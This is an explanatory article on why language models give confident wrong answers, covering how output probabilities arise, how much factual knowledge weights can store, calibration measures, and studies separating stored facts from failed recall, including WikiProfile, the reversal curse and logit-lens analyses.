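# Why language models sound more certain than they are

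## What it means for a language model to know something and to be sure of it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look things up, and the answers are fluent and assured whether or not they are right. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a title and a year, all of which were wrong, and the replies printed in the paper show no sign of doubt.

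The usual name for such output is hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors, meaning false statements without a suitable qualification. On their view, a wrong date with "I am not certain" attached is a guess that the reader can check. Many products now search the web before they answer, which removes part of the difficulty. The rest concerns parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can produce from its trained weights without a search or a supplied document.

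### Tokens, logits and the softmax

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a long calculation whose adjustable constants, the weights or parameters, usually number in the billions. For any text that goes in, the calculation ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

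$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. For example, if the vocabulary held only three tokens, a model given the text "The capital of Australia is" might assign Canberra a logit of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 67% for Canberra, 24% for Sydney and 9% for Melbourne. The program then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws, about one reply in four will name Sydney, and the reader will see "Sydney" without its 24% probability.

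The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Doubling those gaps, so that the scores are 4, 2 and 0, raises Canberra's probability from 67% to 87% but keeps the three cities in the same order. Training can therefore make a model's probabilities much more extreme without changing its preferred answers.

### Pretraining and post-training

The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. In the example, it is about 0.4 if the text continues with Canberra and about 2.4 if it continues with Melbourne. An automatic procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is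 a base model, which Kalai and colleagues describe in statistical terms as approximating the distribution of its training text.

The penalty doesn't measure whether a text is true. A probability of 67% for Canberra is an estimate of how often texts like this one continue with "Canberra". Such an estimate is nearly the same as an estimate of the fact when people write about the subject often and correctly, but it may not be when they rarely write about it or repeat a mistake.

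A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a question with five more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good replies, then reward the replies that people or automatic graders prefer. This post-training changes the same weights, so it can also shift the probabilities the model learned in pretraining.

### Why a prompt is only a partial cue

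A model does not store a copy of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The weights must therefore hold a heavily compressed residue of the text: grammar, common patterns of reasoning, associations between things that often occur together, and some individual facts.

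A model's output alone does not show whether the model memorized an answer or worked it out. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the digits, or it may do the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore separate a model's information about its particular training data from its information about the process that generated the data. When they trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models stored details of individual passages until their capacity was full, and then general patterns that applied across passages replaced the detail.

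A language model calculates its answer from the words of the prompt, whereas a search engine matches a query against stored documents. A prompt that resembles the passage where a fact appeared tends to make the right token more likely, but another wording of the same question may not. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on this effect of wording. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in a context like the one it came from, and it tests recall separately, with questions in other contexts. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there, because the second question is a poorer cue for the association in its weights.

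### How much the weights can hold

The best-known estimate of how much knowledge a language model can store comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented people, drew their names, birth dates, employers and other details independently at random, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. The employer determined the city where a person worked, but a model had to memorise all the other details. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits that any system would have to store to be as accurate, and divided it by the number of parameters. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birth date in their data is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it takes about 16 bits to store.

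Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. But models reached this capacity only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Useless text in the training data reduced capacity further, mostly for rarer facts. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, capacity for useful facts dropped by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances and by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000.

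Later estimates have varied, but none has replaced the 2024 figure. Morris and colleagues obtained roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, but they used random strings of tokens, which contain no names for looking up facts, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter, in very small models that had to memorise random labels. In the newest check, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the larger data sizes, which is close to the 2024 figure.

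Basareh and colleagues do dispute earlier studies' finding that the number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts. With longer training and more careful tuning, they found that the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token, grew far more slowly. But each entity in their data had its own token, so the table grew with the facts, and at the largest size it made up 99% of the model. Commercial models, by contrast, have a fixed vocabulary. The largest dataset also held only 49,920 facts, and it is an open question whether the same law holds for models a million times bigger.

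A reasonable ceiling for an actual model is between 1 and 4 bits per parameter, and the share left for any one kind of fact is probably well below that. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) shows how easily a model can use up this capacity. A model trained only on biographies of 15,000 invented people recalled 83.8% of the facts. When the training data presented the same facts both as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs, recall fell to 18.8%.

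A model's size seems to matter for facts in a way that it no longer does for skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested many models on 1,400 questions of graded obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store, and better training methods do not reduce that. However, part of the trend is built into the test, because the question selection dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right.

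### Why full memory produces confident errors

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that under idealised conditions, the most memory-efficient outcome for a model that runs out of room is worse than gaps or general vagueness. They treat the model as a function that takes a plausible statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether it is one of the stored facts. Facts are rare among plausible statements. For example, a person has one birthday, but the 364 other dates would look just as good. When facts are rare, the memory needed per fact equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores that facts receive and the scores that non-facts receive. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

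Suppose the device gives the top score to every real fact and, by mistake, to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false statements. The divergence is then $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. Storing each fact takes 4 bits if the device accepts one false statement in 16, and 10 bits if it accepts one in 1,024. Each halving of the error rate takes another bit per fact, so in this limit no finite number of bits brings the errors to zero.

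When memory is limited and the penalty is the logarithmic one also used in pretraining, Guo and Li find that the single best arrangement gives all facts high confidence and gives each non-fact either zero or exactly the same score as the facts. The score cannot distinguish this second group of non-facts from knowledge. Small models trained on random strings, and larger ones tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs), showed the same tendency. The proof establishes that limited memory pushes towards confident error, but it concerns a system that judges ready-made statements and has seen every fact, so it does not show how much of the error in everyday use comes from limited memory.

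### True, favoured and assured

"The model is sure" can mean two things, and neither of them is the same as being right. Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. Token probabilities give one measure of it, but they have a weakness: "1961" and "August 4, 1961" compete for probability even though they agree. Yona and colleagues therefore put the question several times and count contradictions. If $A$ is the answer and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the repeats, then

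$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of repeats that contradict } A}{k}$$

Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty a reply conveys, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words. Yona and colleagues measure confidence expressed in words by its decisiveness, the probability a reader would give that the claim is true, judging from the wording alone. Faithfulness is how closely intrinsic and expressed confidence match on each answer.

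Suppose a user asks four models what year the bridge at Harrow Ferry opened. The town and the bridge are invented, but assume the true year is 1931. Each model answers ten times, and the user sees one reply.

| Model | Ten repeats | Reply that the user sees | True? | Intrinsic confidence | Expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1931 nine times, 1913 once | "Possibly 1931, but I may well be wrong." | Yes | 0.9 | Low |
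| B | 1913 nine times, 1931 once | "It opened in 1913." | No | 0.9 | High |
| C | 1931 three times, seven other years once each | "It opened in 1931." | Yes | 0.3 | High |
| D | Ten different years | "It opened in 1926." | No | 0.1 | High |

Model A consistently gives the right year when the question is repeated, but its wording is too tentative. Model C happens to be right, but it sounds more certain than its scattered answers justify, and asking again could produce a different year in the same tone. Model D has the same fault, and its answer is also wrong. A hedge would make D's wording match its uncertainty, which already shows in the repeats. A hedge would not help B, which consistently gives the wrong year in wording that accurately reflects that consistency. Yona and colleagues call errors like B's "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them.

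### Calibration and discrimination

A single answer cannot show whether a stated confidence was reasonable, because an event given a 70% chance can fail to happen even if the estimate was sound. Over many answers, whether the stated confidence was reasonable has a definite meaning and becomes two separate questions.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70%, 70% should be right. The common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

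$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

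Here are ten invented answers, six of them right.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Of the answers given at 90% confidence, four in five are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points. At 60% confidence, one in three is right, and the excess is about 27 points. At 30%, half are right, so confidence is 20 points below accuracy. The expected calibration error averages the sizes of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 26.7 + 0.2 × 20 = 17 points. Average confidence is 69% and overall accuracy is 60%, a difference of only 9 points, because overconfidence in the first two groups and underconfidence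 in the third partly cancel in those averages.

Discrimination is measured by comparing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and the two are tied in 7. Counting each tie as half gives (13 + 3.5) / 24, or 0.69.

Ten answers are far too few to measure calibration properly. In a group of five, the closest possible accuracies to 90% are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of 10 points there. The calibration error also depends on how the analyst divides the answers into groups, so two studies may report different values for similar models partly because they grouped the answers differently.

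Suppose the same ten answers all carry a confidence of 60%. Yona and colleagues use this limiting case to show how little calibration guarantees. The answers form one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the calibration error is zero. All 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is correct on average but doesn't help a reader find the four wrong answers. The opposite can also happen: if each right answer gets 100% and each wrong one gets 90%, the AUROC is a perfect 1 but the calibration error is 36 points. That model is easier to correct, because anyone who has seen its record can learn to read "90%" as "wrong", whereas relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all ten have the same confidence.

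The distinction matters in practice when a developer wants a model to abstain, or decline to answer when an error is likely. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers with nearly perfect calibration, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the simulated model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. They estimate that this loss falls below 5% only once the AUROC reaches 0.95.

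## Facts that are stored but not recalled: the WikiProfile experiment

When a model gives the wrong venue for Oasis's first gig, we can't tell from the error alone whether its weights lack the fact or store it but the model failed to recall it. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model, while a stored one may need only a better cue. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to tell the two cases apart, and in February 2026 they published results for 13 models, including several of the strongest at the time.

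### Ten questions about one fact

The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Calderon and colleagues sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to find statements that end in a specific name, date or other entity. Each fact links two entities: the subject, which comes first in the passage, and the object, which comes later. In the Oasis example, the band is the subject and the Boardwalk club is the object. Its ten questions would look like this:

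| Purpose | Questions | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The passage about Oasis, cut off just before the club's name; the same passage ending in a question about the venue | The Boardwalk |
| Direct recall | 2 | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" with no passage, in formal and in everyday wording | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse recall | 2 | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" with no passage, in formal and in everyday wording | Oasis |
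| Recognition | 4 | Each of the four recall questions with four possible answers | The Boardwalk or Oasis |

The passages have a median length of 100 words. Simple completion resembles pretraining, but a model trained for conversation may continue a sentence sensibly without stating the fact. The second encoding task therefore asks for the fact directly. Calderon and colleagues dropped a fact if any question about it was ambiguous. After these filters and a manual check, 2,150 facts remained.

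Each model answered every question eight times in each of two modes, with thinking and without it. Thinking is text that a model generates as intermediate work before its final answer. In total there were about 4.5 million answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. On a sample of 4,160 answers, its grades agreed with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 98.2% of cases. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

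$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. With eight gradable answers, it needs five correct ones.

The formula excludes refusals and partly correct answers. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would therefore receive the top grade, although these excluded answers made up less than 5% of the total. The models also had instructions to give only the answer, which left little room for hedging. WikiProfile can therefore show that a model failed to recall a fact it had stored, but not how certain the wrong answer sounded.

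### Two definitions and five profiles

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows a fact only if it passes all four recall questions, in both wordings and both directions:

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of encoding tasks for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ is the set of four recall questions. A model that passes everything except the reverse questions about Oasis counts as encoding the fact but not knowing it. The encoding tasks always run with thinking turned off, because a model could otherwise work out the answer in writing and appear to have stored it.

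Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The percentages of facts in each profile are given below for two leading models and the largest version of Gemma 3, Google's family of smaller open models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
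| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. With thinking, the models still failed to recall 11–12%. This last figure is slightly too low, because it counts a fact as recalled if the model succeeds in either mode, and models sometimes fail with thinking on a fact they can recall without it. Even so, failed recall accounts for most of the two models' errors on this test.

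Some of this gap comes from how encoding and recall are defined. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each encoding or recall question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 99% of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. The gap would be 33 points even though the recall questions were no harder than the encoding questions. Real answers about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, the 26–34% figure shouldn't be read as the chance that a model will fail a single question about a stored fact.

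Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at accessing them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. However, direct recall also improved, from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest version to about 47% in the largest. Recall failures became more common mainly because the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could then fail to recall.

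### Rare facts and popular facts

Comparing groups of facts avoids the problem with the definitions, because the same pass rule applies to each group. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest versions of Gemma 3, which had failed to encode much of the material.

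The WikiProfile results suggest that a large model can store a rare fact and still have trouble recalling it. If so, making the model even larger would fix few of its errors on rare facts. Earlier work usually attributed such errors to a lack of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store rarely repeated facts less efficiently supports that explanation.

Rarity still affects storage. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. That gap is only five percentage points, but it means a rare fact was 11 times as likely to be missing. Failed recall accounts for many more of the errors. Page views are an imperfect measure of rarity, because they count readers' visits rather than appearances in training text. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show an even stronger trend.

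Success rates for formal and everyday wording did not differ significantly in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Because these comparisons use averages, a model could still get individual facts right in one wording and wrong in the other, but the results suggest that the recall failures have little to do with the choice of words.

### The reversal curse

The direction of a question mattered more than its wording. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions for 74%. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions.

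This weakness has been known since 2023, when *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The training sentences described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt gave only the description, the right name was no more likely than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

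One explanation is how models are trained. A model trained to predict each token from the preceding ones learns from "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" to get from the band to the club, but the sentence doesn't train it to get from the club to the band. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found evidence for this by comparing models with different training objectives. On one reversal task, GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy, while Llama, which predicts the next token, scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using every training text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

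The multiple-choice results in WikiProfile cast some doubt on this explanation, that the model never learned the link from B to A. When the models were given possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues call picking out the right answer recognition, as distinct from recall. They argue that a model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should fail the reverse question in either format, and that the reversal curse is therefore a failure to recall an association the model has.

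That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. If Oasis is one of four options, the prompt contains the cue for the link that the model did learn, from the band to the club. The model could recall each band's first venue and pick the band whose venue matches, without any stored link from the club to the band. Multiple-choice success shows that the fact is in the weights and can be used, but not that the model stored it in both directions.

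Berglund and colleagues also controlled the order in which each invented fact appeared, whereas a fact from Wikipedia may well appear elsewhere in the training text with its entities the other way round. This may be why GPT-5 scored only 9 points lower on reverse questions rather than failing them altogether. A wrong answer to a reverse question is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A user who asks from the other direction, or offers a few candidate answers, may still get the right one.

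### How thinking recovers a stored fact

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For encoded facts, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts that were not encoded, which Calderon and colleagues give as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Their results for individual models fit the wider range; GPT-5-mini, for example, recovered about 19%. For the strongest models, this share is based on few facts, since only about 2% of the test facts, or some 40, were not encoded in Gemini 3 Pro.

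Thinking increased the share of questions that models trained to think answered correctly almost every time. This suggests that their scores did not rise just because their answers became more varied. More variety could turn eight attempts that all gave the same wrong venue into eight that include the right one twice, which would improve the odds of at least one success without making any single answer reliable. In three versions of Gemma 3, which were only prompted to reason step by step, the share of questions answered correctly almost every time fell. The benefit may therefore depend on training and not just on writing more before answering, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

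Most of the questions need no chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why intermediate text should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026), which shares two authors with the WikiProfile study, tested two mechanisms on short factual questions, which it calls the computational buffer and factual priming.

The computational buffer is the extra calculation a model gets by producing text before its answer. A model does a fixed amount of work for each token, and later tokens can draw on the results, so more text gives it more steps to reach the answer. To separate this effect from the meaning of the text, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped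 less, which suggests that the length of the filler mattered and not just the switch into thinking mode. On the harder set, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Factual priming depends on what the text contains. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off again and put the facts from the model's thinking in the prompt, except the one that revealed the answer. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, related facts helped more than filler of similar length.

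Filler never matched ordinary thinking when a question counted as correct if any of up to 100 attempts gave the right answer, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain to the recalled facts. Those facts may contribute less when the model has only one attempt. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% elsewhere in their paper. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, extra calculation alone accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the single-attempt improvement.

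Priming can also lead to wrong answers, because the model generates its own cues and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate facts with a web search. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false cues and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false cue still did worse, though the difference was apparently much smaller.

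Models may be able to make better use of thinking when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not do their best thinking for recall by default, although they need no special prompt to do so for mathematics or code. Further training with rewards for correct answers improved their recall. Whether thinking also makes a model more willing to say that it doesn't know is a separate question.

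### Whether completing a passage proves storage

The case for failed recall depends on the encoding tasks, but a 100-word passage supplies information as well as a familiar setting. If the passage says that Oasis formed in Manchester in the early 1990s, a model that links Manchester bands of that period with the Boardwalk could complete the sentence correctly without having stored anything about this gig. Calderon and colleagues give a similar example of how a model might infer an answer by thinking. Switching thinking off removes the written steps, but the model can still combine associations when it computes the next token.

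Gemini 2.5 Pro screened 33,709 candidates for WikiProfile to exclude guessable facts, and only 36% passed the checks for a single, specific and non-trivial answer. One remaining passage names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, which would be hard to guess. The smallest version of Gemma 3 was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to complete most of the passages.

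A stronger model can make better guesses, however, so the result for the smallest model doesn't show how much the strongest ones guess. Leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99, but this only excludes guesses that vary between attempts, and a model can make the same guess eight times. A better control would use similar passages about events after a model's training ended, where any correct completion must come from inference or luck. Researchers can also look for stored answers inside the network, but this requires access to the weights, which developers of the strongest commercial models keep private. Without such a control, 95–98% is best treated as a generous estimate of how many of the facts are stored.

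The 2–5% estimate also comes from facts that models were unusually likely to have stored. Calderon and colleagues chose such facts so that they could test small models as well as large ones. Even the rare facts come from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and other websites may repeat them. Bojie Li's finding that accuracy depends on a model's size suggests that storage is still a limit for more obscure facts. Details from local archives, specialist journals or languages with little online text are probably missing much more often. If a model gives the wrong date for a village bridge, it more likely never stored the date, whereas a wrong answer about Oasis may well be a failure of recall.

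## A right answer that can be read inside the model but is not given

Researchers using WikiProfile infer what a model has stored by looking at its answers. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can also examine the calculation that produces a wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* for 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In many failures, they could decode the first token of the right answer partway through the calculation, but the model then gave a different token a higher probability.

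### Decoding an intermediate state

A language model calculates in layers. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 32 of them. At each position in the text the model holds a state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in this case), and each layer adds something to it. Only after the last layer does the model convert the state into logits. To do so, it rescales the state and compares it with a fixed list of numbers for each token, the token's unembedding vector:

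$$z_v = h \cdot w_v$$

Here $h$ is the rescaled final state and $w_v$ is the vector of token $v$. The dot means the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

The logit lens applies this last step early, for example to the state after layer 20, to find which tokens would score highest if the calculation stopped there. Early layers often yield unrelated words. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-specialists, cautions that the lens shows what information a state contains, not what the model will answer or which of that information it uses.

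Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama 2 for the same fact in several wordings, some of which produced the right answer, and used the lens to compare successful and failed recalls. At the layer where the lens did best, the right token ranked first in 78% of successful recalls but only 31% of failed ones. In most failures the right token never reached the top, but in some it rose and later layers suppressed it.

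Ruscio and Thompson asked each model 500 short factual questions from PopQA. Their eight main models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered 14–28% correctly. A model failed a question if the first token of the right answer did not have the highest final logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. The failure counted as readable if, in the middle layers, the right token's best score beat those of up to eight decoys, which were first tokens of answers to similar questions, such as other people's birthplaces. The result depends on how one decodes the model's internal state, so they used three decoding methods.

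| Reader | How it scores a token | Failures that were readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own output step to the intermediate state | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | Converts the intermediate state into an estimate of the final one, then applies the output step | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | Uses a small separate model, trained on other questions to tell right tokens from decoys | 27.2–30.8% |
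| Randomized-label control | Uses the same kind of probe, trained with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right | 10.0–14.9% |

The control measures how often a probe would pass without having learned anything about right answers. Its results are close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. Some of the trained probe's successes must therefore be luck, so its lead over the control, 14 to 21 percentage points, is a safer figure than its raw success rate. The logit lens and the tuned reader have no equivalent control. The three readers' sets of readable failures overlapped only partly, and between 9.8% and 16.0% of failures passed under all three.

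A readable answer is not necessarily one that the model "believes". The wrong token that eventually wins need not be among the decoys, so it may already be ahead of the right one in the middle layers. Later layers may also not use the information that can be decoded. Ruscio and Thompson found that this information usually affected the final scores. When they erased the right token's direction from the state at the layer where the lens read it most strongly, that token lost 1.4 to 3.5 logits against its rival in the final scores. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect. They call this result provisional for the eight main models because of a flaw in how they matched records, but it held in five Qwen3 models that the flaw did not affect.

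### The selection margin

The right token wins only if its final logit exceeds that of its strongest rival. Ruscio and Thompson call the difference the selection margin. If $a$ is the right token and $b$ its strongest rival, then

$$M = z_a - z_b = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

A positive margin means the right token ranks first. To find out where a negative margin comes from, they averaged the final states over all 500 questions and wrote each state as this average $\bar h$ plus a deviation $\Delta h$. The margin then splits exactly into two parts:

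$$M = \underbrace{\bar h \cdot (w_a - w_b)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot (w_a - w_b)}_{\text{specific to the question}}$$

The baseline is one token's advantage over the other in an average question of this kind. It partly reflects word frequency. Across tokens, baseline logits correlated at about 0.5 to 0.57 with the logarithm of token frequency in ordinary text.

Suppose a user asks where the painter Ilse Varn was born. She is invented, but assume that the right answer is Lübeck, that each city is a single token and that the model produces these logits:

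| | Baseline | Specific to the question | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lübeck (right) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Berlin (wrong) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Margin | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

In the middle layers, Lübeck outscores eight other people's birthplaces, so it is readable. The question supports the two cities almost equally, but Berlin is a far more common word and starts two logits ahead. If the other tokens have negligible probability, the softmax turns the margin into Lübeck's probability:

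$$p_{\text{Lübeck}} = \frac{e^{9.0}}{e^{9.0} + e^{11.5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.5}} \approx 0.08$$

Berlin gets the remaining 92%. If the user asks ten times, about nine replies will name Berlin, which gives the answer an intrinsic confidence of about 0.9. A reply that stated this confidence accurately would still mislead the user, even though the model's intermediate states contain evidence for Lübeck. If the margin were −0.2, Berlin would have a probability of only 55%, and repeated answers would expose the doubt. But a program that always picks the most probable token would name Berlin every time in both cases.

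In the actual failures, the baseline favoured the wrong token 67–82% of the time. The wrong token's average lead was 1.1 to 2.0 logits, depending on the model. The lead remained when Ruscio and Thompson calculated the baseline from neutral Wikipedia text instead of the test questions. These results don't explain why training supports some associations more than others.

### Raising the answer and removing the head start

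Ruscio and Thompson tried to remove the head start of frequent words by erasing the direction in the final state most closely tied to word frequency. The models then leaned towards rarer words, and in one Qwen model the right token gained about one logit on its rival. But the right token reached first place in only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% after a random change of the same size. One possible reason is that the right token often trails by more than the head start, as in the invented example, where Lübeck would still trail by 0.5 logits without the two-logit baseline.

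Raising support for the right answer worked far better. A token's support is how much of the model's internal state points along that token's vector, and increasing it raises the token's logit. Ruscio and Thompson set the right token's support to the median for the model's own successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83.0–92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of equal size. Adjusting the rival's support alone recovered 2.6–7.6% of failures.

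The high success rate is less surprising than it looks, because the experimenters had to know the right answer in order to raise its support. The rate also depends on how much they raised it. In the smallest Llama model, recovery fell from 83% to 32% when they used the lower quartile of successful answers instead of the median. The edit would work just as well on a fact the model had never learned, so it shows that the right token loses because it lacks support at the last step, but not why it lacks that support.

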